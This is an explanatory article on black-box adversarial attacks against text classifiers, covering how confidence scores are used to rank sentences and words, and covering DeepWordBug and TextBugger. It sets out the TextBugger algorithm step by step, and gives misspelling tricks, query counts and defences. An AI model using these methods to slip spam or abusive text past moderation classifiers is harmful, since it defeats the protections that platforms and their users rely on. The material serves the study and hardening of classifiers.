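# Black-box text attacks that rank sentences and then words by confidence score

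## What a text classifier with confidence scores tells an outsider

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Companies use classifiers to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and to flag abusive comments. Several companies rent out their classifiers through an API, an interface that receives text from a customer's software and returns an answer. A small change to a text, such as a misspelling or a synonym, can make the classifier choose the wrong category even though the meaning stays the same to a human reader. Researchers call the changed text an adversarial example and the procedure for finding it an attack. One family of attacks requires no access to the classifier's internal workings. These attacks use the confidence scores that many classifiers return with their answers to find the sentences, and then the words, that most affect a prediction,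 and they edit those words.

Given the invented film review "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat", a sentiment classifier might return "negative, 0.96; positive, 0.04". "Negative" is the label, and 0.96 is its confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the classifier returns for a label. The score of label y on text x is usually written F_y(x). *TEXTBUGGER* (Li et al., 2018) describes a commercial service, ParallelDots, whose sentiment API returned scores for positive, neutral and negative that added up to 1. The label was the class with the highest score. A score of 0.96 doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is right 96 times in 100, but an attacker only needs the score to change when the text changes.

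### Three levels of access

An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines this attacker as one who knows the system's training data, architecture and settings. Having the model lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how fast the score would change if the numbers that represent a word inside the model shifted slightly. One calculation gives a value for every word in the text. Few outsiders ever have this access. NIST says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

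An attacker with black-box access can send texts to the classifier and read its answers but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or training data. Each text sent and answer received is one query. If the answer includes confidence scores, NIST calls the attack score-based. If the answer is only a label, the attacker has label-only access, which *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) describes as getting the classifier's final decision without the scores. Many papers call these two settings "soft-label" and "hard-label". *Learning to Attack* (2020) also includes a blind attacker, who gets no answer at all and rarely does well.

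Researchers disagree about which kind of black-box access is most common. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, call the score-based setting the most prevalent in practice and name Microsoft Azure and MetaMind as examples. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, write that most real-world APIs do not provide scores. Two examples are weak evidence for the first claim, and Guo and colleagues give no count to support the second. The answer also depends on the kind of classifier. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) covers large language models that are instructed to classify text. They answer in ordinary words, which software then maps to a label, so this procedure produces no score unless the operator adds one.

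### What counts as success

Suppose the classifier labels a text x correctly as y. The attacker wants a text x' that satisfies two conditions:

- the label of x' differs from y;
- S(x, x') ≥ ε, where S measures how similar the two texts are and ε is a threshold that the attacker sets in advance.

Li and colleagues state the problem in this form, as does *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the widely used attack TextFooler. Without the similarity condition the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could simply replace a negative review with a positive one. The attacker can compute S on their own machine, so checking it uses no queries.

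There are several ways to compute S, and they can give different results. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It suits misspellings such as "dul" for "dull", which is one edit. But it ignores meaning, so "full" is also one edit from "dull", while "tedious", which means much the same as "dull", is six edits away. The common alternative uses sentence embeddings. A language model computes a list of numbers for each sentence, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Li and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8.

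Embedding similarity is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Li and colleagues found that some word embeddings place "worst" and "better" close together, though swapping one for the other would badly distort a film review. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, compared embedding similarity and edit distance with a language model's judgments of whether the texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those judgments, while edit distance had a weak inverse correlation (−0.37). The two therefore measure different things, and 0.57 is too low for embedding similarity to stand in for meaning, even if one trusts the model's judgments.

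The measures are meant to approximate a human reader. A changed label is an error by the classifier only if people would still give the text its old label. If they would not, the classifier may be right about the altered text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found many such cases. In one, TextFooler changed a review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier switched from positive to negative, a reasonable label for the new text. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its similarity thresholds to match human judgments and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

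Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Readers gave 28.14% of the altered texts a label other than the original one. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for roughly 17 percentage points. Readers recovered the right label for 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler but only 55.4%, little better than chance, of those altered by two other attacks, BAE and CLARE.

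How closely an altered text must match the original depends on what the text is for. Morris and colleagues list four things an attack may have to preserve: meaning, grammar, character-level similarity to the original, and the appearance of an unaltered text. Someone who distributes pirated documents can ignore the last, because readers know someone has tampered with the file and do not mind.

### Too many texts to try

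The obvious method is to try every altered text and keep one that works. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of candidates as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text with W words and T possible substitutes for each word. Each word has T + 1 options because it can also be left alone, and the 1 subtracted at the end is the text in which nothing changes.

The nine-word review above, with two substitutes for each word, has 3^9 − 1 = 19,682 altered versions. An invented film review with 12 sentences of 18 words each is more typical, since its 216 words are close to the average length in IMDB, a standard research collection of film reviews. With five substitutes per word, a single sentence has about 10^14 versions, and trying them all at a hundred queries a second would take some 32,000 years. The whole review has about 10^168 versions. The similarity condition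 removes most of these but still leaves far too many to try, since about 5 × 10^23 versions differ from the original in exactly ten words.

Attackers therefore use a search that may miss the best solution, or find none. The usual search estimates how much each word matters to the prediction and ranks the words accordingly. Starting with the top-ranked word, the attacker tries substitutes, keeps the one that lowers the original label's confidence most, and moves on to the next word until the label changes. For the nine-word review this takes at most 28 queries: one for the original, nine to rank the words and eighteen to try the substitutes. For the 216-word review with five substitutes per word, the maximum is 1,297. The search saves queries by treating words one at a time, so it can overlook a pair of edits that would work only together.

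Li and colleagues changed a randomly chosen 10% of the words in film reviews and fooled their three test classifiers on only 0.8% to 2.7% of the texts. Their own method, which used gradients on these classifiers, succeeded on 80% to 95% while changing a similar or smaller share of the words. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from choosing better places to edit and how much from making better edits.

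### Why a score guides the search and a label hardly does

An outsider has no gradients. The simplest replacement is to remove a word, send the shortened text and see how far the score falls. This fall is the word's deletion score, a measure with a history and some faults of its own. For the nine-word review the answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text sent | Answer with scores | Label-only answer |
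|---|---|---|
| Whole review | negative, 0.96 | negative |
| Without "plot" | negative, 0.95 | negative |
| Without "flat" | negative, 0.88 | negative |
| Without "dull" | negative, 0.81 | negative |

An attacker who sees the scores can learn from four queries that "dull" matters most, with a deletion score of 0.96 − 0.81 = 0.15, and that "plot" barely matters. The same queries wouldn't reveal this if the classifier returned only labels. A two-way classifier changes its label only when the score crosses 0.5, and removing one word from a clearly negative review seldom moves the score that far.

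The score also helps in the replacement step. Suppose that replacing "dull" with "slow" lowers the score to 0.74. The label is still "negative", but an attacker who sees the score knows that the edit helped and can build on it. Yoo and colleagues express the goal as raising 1 − F_y(x'), which lets an attacker compare candidates even when none of them changes the label.

Label-only attacks exist, but they need extra queries to get information that a score would give them directly. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, repeatedly blanks out random words and counts how often the label stays the same when a given word is kept.

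How much the scores help depends on the attack. Moraffah and Liu tested MAYA, which rewrites whole sentences, both with scores and with labels only. Across three classifiers and three datasets, the version with scores always succeeded more often, by a modest 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points. MAYA uses the scores only to pick the lowest-scoring rewrite from a set. Rewriting a sentence also changes the text more than replacing a word does, so it probably has a better chance of changing the label on its own. The case for scores is stronger when each edit is small and the attacker has to combine several.

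### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into misclassified ones. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, from which the rate can be calculated. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a Google language model that they had trained to classify IMDB reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack succeeded on (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9, or about 85%, of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

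The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes. Changing ten words in the 216-word review gives a rate of 4.6%, and the rate in the BERT experiment was 6.1%. A low rate does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since a single "not" can reverse a review.

The query count is the number of texts the attacker sends to the classifier. Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 queries for a review in the same experiment. Attackers often work under a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed for one text. Guo and colleagues justify a limit on the grounds that queries cost money and a long run of nearly identical texts could expose the sender. Liang and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per text in their main comparison. Whether a given budget is practical depends on prices and usage limits.

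The three numbers mean little without the similarity condition used to obtain them. Yoo and colleagues point out that a looser definition of a valid text gives the search more candidates and so raises the success rate, even if the search itself is no better. They also complain that researchers often changed the search method and the permitted edits together, which makes it impossible to tell which change caused the improvement.

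### Who runs such searches

Much of this work tests how easily a classifier breaks. Developers may also use the results to repair the classifier through adversarial training, in which they add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Poor examples can lower a model's accuracy. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output did so, while training on the output of their stricter version did not. Some testing doesn't use a search or confidence scores. Tran's perturber, a tool from IBM Research, applies any one of 68 kinds of edit to a text so that testers can see whether a language model's answer changes.

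The method would be as useful to a spammer or a writer of abusive posts as to a tester, but there is little evidence that such people use it. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real web pages to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The detector worked on images, so the finding does not carry over directly to text.

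## 2016 to 2018: scoring each word by deleting it

Before attackers ranked words by deletion score, researchers used much the same calculation to explain what a classifier had learned. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased parts of a neural network's input or internal state and measured how much its answer changed. In one set of experiments, they erased whole words from the input to three sentiment classifiers trained on sentences from film reviews.

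Their measure was the relative change in the correct label's log-likelihood, meaning the logarithm of its confidence score. Deleting "dull" from the nine-word review lowered the confidence from 0.96 to 0.81, which raises the negative logarithm from 0.041 to 0.211, a relative change of about 4.2. Within a single text, this measure always puts the words in the same order as the deletion score, because both grow as the remaining confidence shrinks, and both can be computed without access to the network's internals.

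In the most accurate of the three classifiers, "wonderful" had an average importance of 9.5 and "worst" 7.7, compared with 1.7 for "love". Some words had negative scores. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in the unfavourable sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which means that it pushed the classifier toward the wrong label. A developer can learn from this that the classifier handles concessions badly, and an attacker can learn to leave such words alone.

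Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This is close to an attacker's goal, and in a footnote they compared it with adversarial examples. They saw the difference as mainly one of purpose. Adversarial examples look like ordinary text and expose a flaw, while the deletions were meant to explain a decision. Their search also relied on the classifier's internal representation of each word, which an outsider doesn't have.

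Attackers took up the idea within months. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used gradients when they had the model. When they did not, they sent the classifier copies of a text with parts hidden, and used the answers to decide what to insert, alter or remove. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, defined the contribution of a word w to label y as follows:

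- F_y(x) − F_y(x without w), if the label stays the same;
- F_y(x) + F_z(x without w), if deleting w changes the label to z.

The first line is the ordinary deletion score. The second ranks every word whose deletion changes the label above all the others. If deleting one word changes a review's result from "negative, 0.96" to "positive, 0.55", the word's contribution is 1.51 instead of 0.51. But Samanta and Mehta considered word-by-word scoring too slow for texts of several paragraphs and approximated it with gradients, so their attack required access to the model's internals.

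### DeepWordBug's four scores

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) kept the word-by-word scoring but dropped the gradients in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their attack, DeepWordBug, ranks the words and then misspells the highest-ranked ones. They cite Samanta and Mehta's paper but not the 2016 work on erasure, which may have influenced them only indirectly, if at all.

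They proposed four ways to score the word x_i in a text of n words:

- **Replace-1 score:** F_y(x) − F_y(x with x_i replaced by an unknown word).
- **Temporal head score:** F_y(x_1 … x_i) − F_y(x_1 … x_(i−1)). This compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it.
- **Temporal tail score:** F_y(x_i … x_n) − F_y(x_(i+1) … x_n). This compares the text from the word onward with the text from the next word onward.
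- **Combined score:** the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses.

An "unknown" word is one that the classifier's dictionary lacks. An outsider can produce one by typing a nonsense string. For "dull" in the nine-word review, the calculations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score | First text | Second text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
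| Replace-1 | Whole review: 0.96 | "The plot is dqll and the jokes fall flat": 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Head | "The plot is dull": 0.90 | "The plot is": 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Tail | "dull and the jokes fall flat": 0.95 | "and the jokes fall flat": 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | | | 0.48 |

The head score suits a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and updates its state at each word. But the score ignores everything after the word being scored, so Gao and colleagues added the tail score.

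### Misspelling the words at the top

DeepWordBug then edits each top-ranked word by swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter, deleting one or inserting one. "Artist" can become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst", respectively. A swap counts as an edit distance of 2 and each of the others as 1.

People can usually still read the misspelled word, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word. This explains why the choice among the four edits made little difference in the experiments, apart from the swap, which uses up the permitted edit distance twice as fast. Changing the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference. This treatment of misspellings also gives the Replace-1 score an advantage over plain deletion, because the text used for scoring looks the same to the classifier as the text with the misspelling.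 The score therefore measures the actual effect of the edit, at least for the first word the attacker changes.

### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, including news articles, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and spam email. They attacked two classifiers. Word-LSTM was a recurrent network that processed words in both directions. Char-CNN took single characters as input and was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the text. The attack could make edits up to a total edit distance of 30. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, as a percentage of the accuracy before the attack.

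| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper's main results, falls of 68% and 48%, use the best score for each classifier. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network an API uses can't choose the best score in advance. Replace-1 looks like the safest option, since it was far ahead on Char-CNN and only five points behind the best on Word-LSTM. The head score did no better than chance on Char-CNN, probably because a convolutional network doesn't build its prediction from left to right.

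All four scores also beat a ranking by gradient on Word-LSTM. When the model classified Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the gradient ranking lowered its accuracy from 95.5% to 86.9%, while the combined score lowered it to 36.2%. Gao and colleagues concluded that a gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. This is plausible for this attack because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a word's representation, and a misspelling replaces the whole representation. In a shorter version of the paper for an IEEE workshop, Gao and colleagues reported that accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 87% to 26%.

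These figures depend on allowing many edits. Thirty misspellings amount to 16% of the words in an average email from the spam dataset, but about 74% of the words in an average item from the news dataset, which has 41. Vijayaraghavan (2019) objected in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that so many misspellings can destroy a text's meaning. One of Gao and colleagues' examples contains "sujbect", "hvae", "ststem" and "caethage" in a single sentence.

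The random baseline is also puzzling on the news items. Thirty random edits to a 41-word text should hit most of the important words, yet they lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while edits chosen by the combined score lowered it to 24.8%. The comparison is easier to believe on longer texts. On favourable and unfavourable Yelp reviews, which average about 130 words, accuracy was 95.4% after random edits and 34.5% after edits chosen by the tail score.

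Some of the effect on email had little to do with ranking. About 70% of the unknown words in the spam dataset occurred in spam, so a misspelling made the classifier more likely to label a message as spam. The attack therefore worked better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which is what a spammer needs. This bias may also explain why random edits did unusually well on this dataset, cutting accuracy by almost 30%.

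Gao and colleagues tried three defences. Rejecting answers with low confidence would have caught few attacks on the spam filter, because 90% of the successful ones produced a wrong label with a score above 0.9. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered texts from about 12% to 62% but slightly lowered it on ordinary ones. An automatic spelling corrector did more against single-letter edits. On news items, it raised accuracy from 12.3% to 82.1% when the attack had inserted a letter, and from 14.1% to 62.4% when it had deleted one. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy only to 33.7%.

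### One query per word

Flat ranking here means computing a score for every word before changing any. The 216-word example review needs 216 queries, one for each word, plus one for the unaltered text. A review twice as long needs twice as many word queries. If the attacker changes ten words, 206 of the 216 word queries scored words that stayed the same.

After scoring the words, DeepWordBug sends hardly any queries. It works down the list and misspells each word until it reaches the permitted edit distance, without checking the score along the way. This saves queries but can waste edits, since the label may have changed long before the last misspelling.

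The other scores can require more queries. Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in a single pass, but only someone with access to the network's internals can read its prediction after each word. An attacker without that access has to send every opening fragment separately. The combined score requires all the opening and closing fragments, which come to 431 different texts for the example review, not counting an empty one. Against a classifier that reads characters, ranking each of the review's 1,200 characters takes about 1,200 queries. Later attacks used fewer queries to rank words.

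### When two words carry the same evidence

Because a deletion score tests one word while all the others stay, it can hide the most important words in a review that makes the same point twice. Suppose that a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and that either is enough to convince the classifier (the numbers are again invented):

| Words deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
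| None | 0.992 | |
| "terrible" | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| "awful" | 0.989 | 0.003 |
| "slow" | 0.970 | 0.022 |
| "terrible" and "awful" | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Flat ranking puts "slow" first and may place the other two words far down the list, although deleting both would change the label. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, "terrible" appears to have no effect. If the classifier simply added up the evidence from each word, the two strong words would still rank at the top, by tiny margins. The ranking goes wrong when either strong word can substitute for the other in the classifier's score.

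Liang, Li and colleagues give an example of edits that have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A classifier labelled a text about roads in Boston "Building" with 83.7% confidence. When each edit was tried alone, removing a word lowered this confidence by 27.3 points, inserting an invented fact lowered it by 17.5, and altering another word lowered it by 10.1. If these effects simply added up, making all three edits would leave the confidence at 28.8%. With all three, the classifier chose "Means of Transportation" with 95.7% confidence, so its confidence in "Building" was at most 4.3%.

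Testing every pair of words would reveal such combinations, but the example review has 23,220 pairs. Ranking the remaining words again after each edit takes fewer queries, at most 215 extra the first time. Once "terrible" is gone, deleting "awful" lowers the score by 0.56, so "awful" moves to the top of the ranking. But the attacker still has to change "terrible" first, and the original ranking gives no reason to do that.

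DeepWordBug's head and tail scores should avoid part of this problem. If "terrible" comes before "awful" in the review, the head score of "terrible" compares two fragments that end before "awful", and the tail score of "awful" compares two fragments without "terrible". In the experiments, though, the combined score was barely better than Replace-1 on Word-LSTM and much worse on Char-CNN. Either redundancy was not the main obstacle there, or thirty edits were enough to reach both words anyway.

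### Scores for sentences nobody would write

Deleting a word often leaves a sentence that is ungrammatical or makes no sense, but a classifier still returns a score for it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that such a score can mean little. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, a reading-comprehension model used a short passage to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

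The average question in that test shrank to 2.3 words. People scored 80.6 with the full questions but 31.7 with the shortened ones, and they found the remaining words about as sensible as words left by random deletion. Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, arguing that models are trained to give high confidence on real sentences but not to give low confidence on nonsense. They worked mostly on tasks with paired inputs, such as a question and a passage, but reported similar results for sentiment analysis.

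The finding that word rankings are unstable may matter more to an attacker. In another question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A flat ranking is computed before the first edit, so it can be out of date by the second.

Deletion scores can still be useful despite these two results. Feng and colleagues accept that scores computed on a complete sentence usually pick out words that people also consider important, and the worst failures came after many deletions. Removing one word from a 216-word review changes it little, while the fragments used to compute head and tail scores are much less like ordinary reviews. An attacker also needs only a fair guess about which edit will lower the score, not an explanation that makes sense to people. Deletion is a weaker guide when the attacker plans to substitute a synonym, because the classifier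 may respond differently to a missing word than to a new one.

As one remedy, Feng and colleagues trained their model further to stay accurate on normal texts and become uncertain on the shortened ones. Accuracy on the reading task rose from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". The researchers wanted better explanations, and it is unclear whether this training would hinder an attack. It could even help the attacker if it made deletion scores follow meaning more closely.

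The other remedy is to change the measurement. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argued that erasing a word produces a sentence unlike anything in the training data and therefore a misleading score. They proposed marginalizing the word instead, by averaging the model's predictions over the words that could replace it, weighted by how likely each one is. The sentences stay natural, but an outsider would have to query the model for every substitute. With five substitutes per word, ranking the example review would take 1,080 queries instead of 216.

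## December 2018: TextBugger ranks sentences first, then words

Flat ranking uses most of its queries on words that the attacker never changes. Li and colleagues designed TextBugger to avoid this by scoring whole sentences before any words. They wanted to attack commercial services, which limit free use, so using fewer queries made the attack more practical.

Li and colleagues base the design on the claim that most sentences in an opinionated text describe facts, and that the opinion usually depends on only a few sentences. If so, an attacker can search in two stages, first finding those few sentences with few queries and then ranking only the words inside them. The white-box version of TextBugger skips the sentence stage because it can use gradients to score every word.

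### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a text x that the classifier correctly labels y, and sends it once to get F_y(x). The search then runs as follows:

1. Split x into sentences s_1, …, s_n. Li and colleagues used spaCy, a free software library for processing language.
2. Send each sentence to the classifier alone. The original label's confidence, F_y(s_i), is the sentence score.
3. Drop every sentence that gets a label other than y when it stands alone. Sort the rest from the highest sentence score to the lowest.
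4. Compute the deletion score of each word w_j in the top sentence, F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_j), and sort the words by it.
5. Make five altered versions of the top word. Send the text with each version in place, and keep the version b with the largest value of F_y(x') − F_y(x' with b in place of w_j), where x' is the text as edited so far.
6. Compare the edited text with the original. If the similarity has fallen to 0.8 or below, the attack has failed. If the label has changed, it has succeeded. Otherwise go on to the next word and, after the last word of the sentence, to the next sentence.

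Li and colleagues call the altered words "bugs". There are five kinds, shown here with their own examples for "foolish":

- a space inside the word ("f oolish"), only for words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real ones;
- a missing letter, never the first or last ("folish");
- two adjacent letters swapped, again leaving the first and last alone ("fooilsh"), only for words longer than four letters;
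- a character replaced by one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish");
- a different word with a similar embedding ("silly").

Under these limits, only five-letter words qualify for all five edits. "Foolish" is too long for the inserted space. For the last kind of edit, Li and colleagues looked up the word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. The neighbours are not always synonyms. In one successful attack, "No" replaced "no", and the capital letter alone affected the prediction.

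Most of these edits, like DeepWordBug's misspellings, work by turning a known word into an unknown one. According to Li and colleagues, DeepWordBug picks an edit at random, while TextBugger uses up to five queries per word to find the best one. They give this as one reason TextBugger needs to change fewer words.

The published descriptions of step 4 differ. In their paper and poster, Li and colleagues define the deletion score for a word in the whole text. In their conference slides, they define it for a word in the sentence s_i, which could mean deleting the word from the sentence alone. Either version takes one query per word. Scoring the sentence alone removes the influence of the other sentences, so the confidence score can fall further, but the attacker doesn't need to change the classification of that sentence alone.

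Even when a sentence is scored on its own, its words can all get about the same score. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a classifier labelled positive. Deleting any one word left the label positive with a confidence of 1.0. The calculations below use the whole-text version.

It is also unclear whether to compute deletion scores for the second sentence's words on the original text or the edited text. The formula refers to the original x, but by then the attacker has edited the first sentence. Using the edited text would take no extra queries and would give a ranking that reflects those edits.

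As printed, the algorithm also abandons the whole text when the similarity falls too low, although undoing the last edit and trying another word might still work. It keeps the best of the five versions even if all five raise the confidence in the original label.

### A four-sentence example

Suppose a two-way classifier labels the following review negative with a confidence of 0.96. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

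| Sentence | Sentence score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I saw the film on its opening night. | 0.55 | Third |
| The story is awful and the ending makes no sense. | 0.98 | First |
| The young lead gives a charming performance. | 0.30 | Dropped |
| By the last hour I wanted to leave. | 0.90 | Second |

A score of 0.30 for "negative" means 0.70 for "positive", so TextBugger removes the third sentence. The opening sentence only states a fact, but a two-way classifier has to label it "positive" or "negative", and here it narrowly chooses "negative". If the service had a "neutral" label, TextBugger would probably have removed the opening sentence too.

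The attacker now deletes each word of the second sentence in turn, keeping the rest of the review. Li and colleagues did not skip common words such as "the", because they found that these also affect predictions. This step therefore takes ten queries, one for each word.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| no | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| sense | 0.91 | 0.05 |
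| story | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ending | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| each of the other five | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The attacker starts with "awful", which has five letters, so every kind of edit is possible. "Awfl", "afwul" and "awfu1" all become the same unknown word and lower the confidence to 0.74. "Aw ful" becomes two unknown words and lowers it to 0.70, while "terrible" leaves it at 0.95. The attacker keeps "aw ful". The label is still negative, so the attacker edits "no" next.

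This has taken 20 queries: one for the review, four for the sentences, ten for the words and five for the altered versions. Flat ranking would have taken 39 to reach the same point, because it needs a query for each of the review's 33 words.

### How many sentences carry the opinion

Some evidence supports the claim that a few sentences are enough. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) trained a program to recognise subjective sentences, using snippets of film criticism and sentences from plot summaries. They then classified film reviews, which averaged 32 sentences, from extracts alone. For Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word, the five most subjective sentences were almost as informative as the full review, with only about 22% of its words. A second standard classifier came close to its full-review accuracy with extracts of 15 sentences.

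But the remaining sentences also contained some opinion. When Pang and Lee gave the two classifiers only the sentences their program had marked as objective, accuracy was still 71% and 67%. Guessing would have given 50%, because half the reviews were positive.

For *Discovering fine-grained sentiment with latent variable structured prediction models* (Täckström and McDonald, 2011), two annotators labelled every sentence in 294 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, music and video games. In the negative reviews, 62% of the sentences were negative, 5% were positive, and 33% were neutral, mixed or irrelevant. At that rate, a negative review of 12 sentences would have about seven that express the verdict. Positive reviews were less uniform, with 53% positive sentences and 8% negative ones.

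Both findings can be true, because sentences in a review repeat one another. Five of them can be enough to predict the label even if many others support it too. This repetition makes an attack harder, because weakening the five best sentences may leave several more that still support the original label.

### Enough for the label, or needed for it

A sentence can matter to a classifier in two ways, and each has its own test. Sending the sentence alone shows whether it is enough to produce the label. Deleting it from the text shows whether the label depends on it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of classifiers, turned both tests into measures. For a passage r taken from a text x, they are:

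- sufficiency = F_y(x) − F_y(r)
- comprehensiveness = F_y(x) − F_y(x without r)

A low sufficiency value means that the passage is nearly enough by itself to support the label. F_y(x) is the same for every sentence of a text, so sorting by TextBugger's sentence score is the same as sorting by sufficiency, lowest value first. Comprehensiveness is the deletion score of a whole passage. TextBugger therefore ranks sentences by how well they support the label alone, and words by how much the label depends on them. The word ranking seems closer to the attacker's goal of removing evidence.

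For some classifiers, scoring each sentence alone and scoring the text without it rank the sentences in the same order. Suppose the classifier starts from a constant b and adds evidence e_i for each sentence, so that the log-odds of label y are b + e_1 + … + e_n. (For confidence p, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)).) A sentence alone gives b + e_i, and removing it from the text lowers the total by e_i, so both tests put the sentence with the largest e_i first. The orders can differ only if the effect of one sentence depends on the others.

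Even then, the two results can differ greatly in size, and TextBugger's choice has an advantage when they do. If "terrible" and "awful" are in separate sentences, deleting either sentence may still change the score very little because the other remains, but each sentence gets a high score on its own and ranks near the top.

Film reviews seem to have this kind of redundancy. DeYoung and colleagues used LIME, which estimates the importance of words from a classifier's answers to many altered texts, and then kept or removed the words it ranked highest. Averaged over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of the words, keeping only the selected words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for randomly chosen words. Removing the selected words lowered it by 0.187, compared with 0.058 for randomly chosen words. The top-ranked words were nearly enough for the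 label, but the classifier remained fairly confident without them. This test selected words instead of sentences, but repeated opinions should have a similar effect on both.

### Contrast, negation and sarcasm

The two tests can rank sentences differently when meaning runs across a full stop. Täckström and McDonald's annotators marked "Is this good? No." as negative, although their software split it into two sentences. Neither half says much alone. A slightly longer case shows what this does to the search. Suppose that a classifier labels the three sentences below negative with a confidence of 0.93 when they appear together (these figures are also invented):

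| Sentence | Sentence alone | Review without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I expected to love this film. | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| I did not. | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| The cinema was cold. | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

TextBugger would begin with the sentence about the cold cinema, although deleting that whole sentence lowers the score by only 0.02. Following the printed algorithm, it would edit all four of the sentence's words before moving on to "I did not." The wasted edits would use up some of the permitted loss of similarity, so the attack might fail before it reaches "I did not."

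Reviews that mix praise with a negative verdict cause a similar problem. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, found that film reviewers often build up expectations and then overturn them. One review begins "This film should be brilliant", praises the plot, the actors and the supporting cast, and concludes that the film "can't hold up". Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, also noted that negative reviews often mention pleasant scenes. TextBugger would probably drop the sentences of praise. That is usually right, since misspelling "brilliant" in a negative review would make it look more negative. But the filter also prevents TextBugger from changing "should", which may be part of why the classifier labeled the review negative.

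The effect of sarcasm depends on what the classifier has learned. "Another triumph for the director" looks positive on its own, so TextBugger discards it when attacking a negative review. If the classifier recognises the sentence as sarcastic after a list of complaints, deleting it would have lowered the confidence in "negative". If the classifier misses the sarcasm, scoring the sentence alone and deleting it from the review both treat it as praise. A reader would disagree, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to move the score.

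A sentence can also rank high without containing a good word to edit. Pang and colleagues quote "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which has no obviously negative word. TextBugger might rank this sentence high even though deleting any one word barely changes the classifier's confidence.

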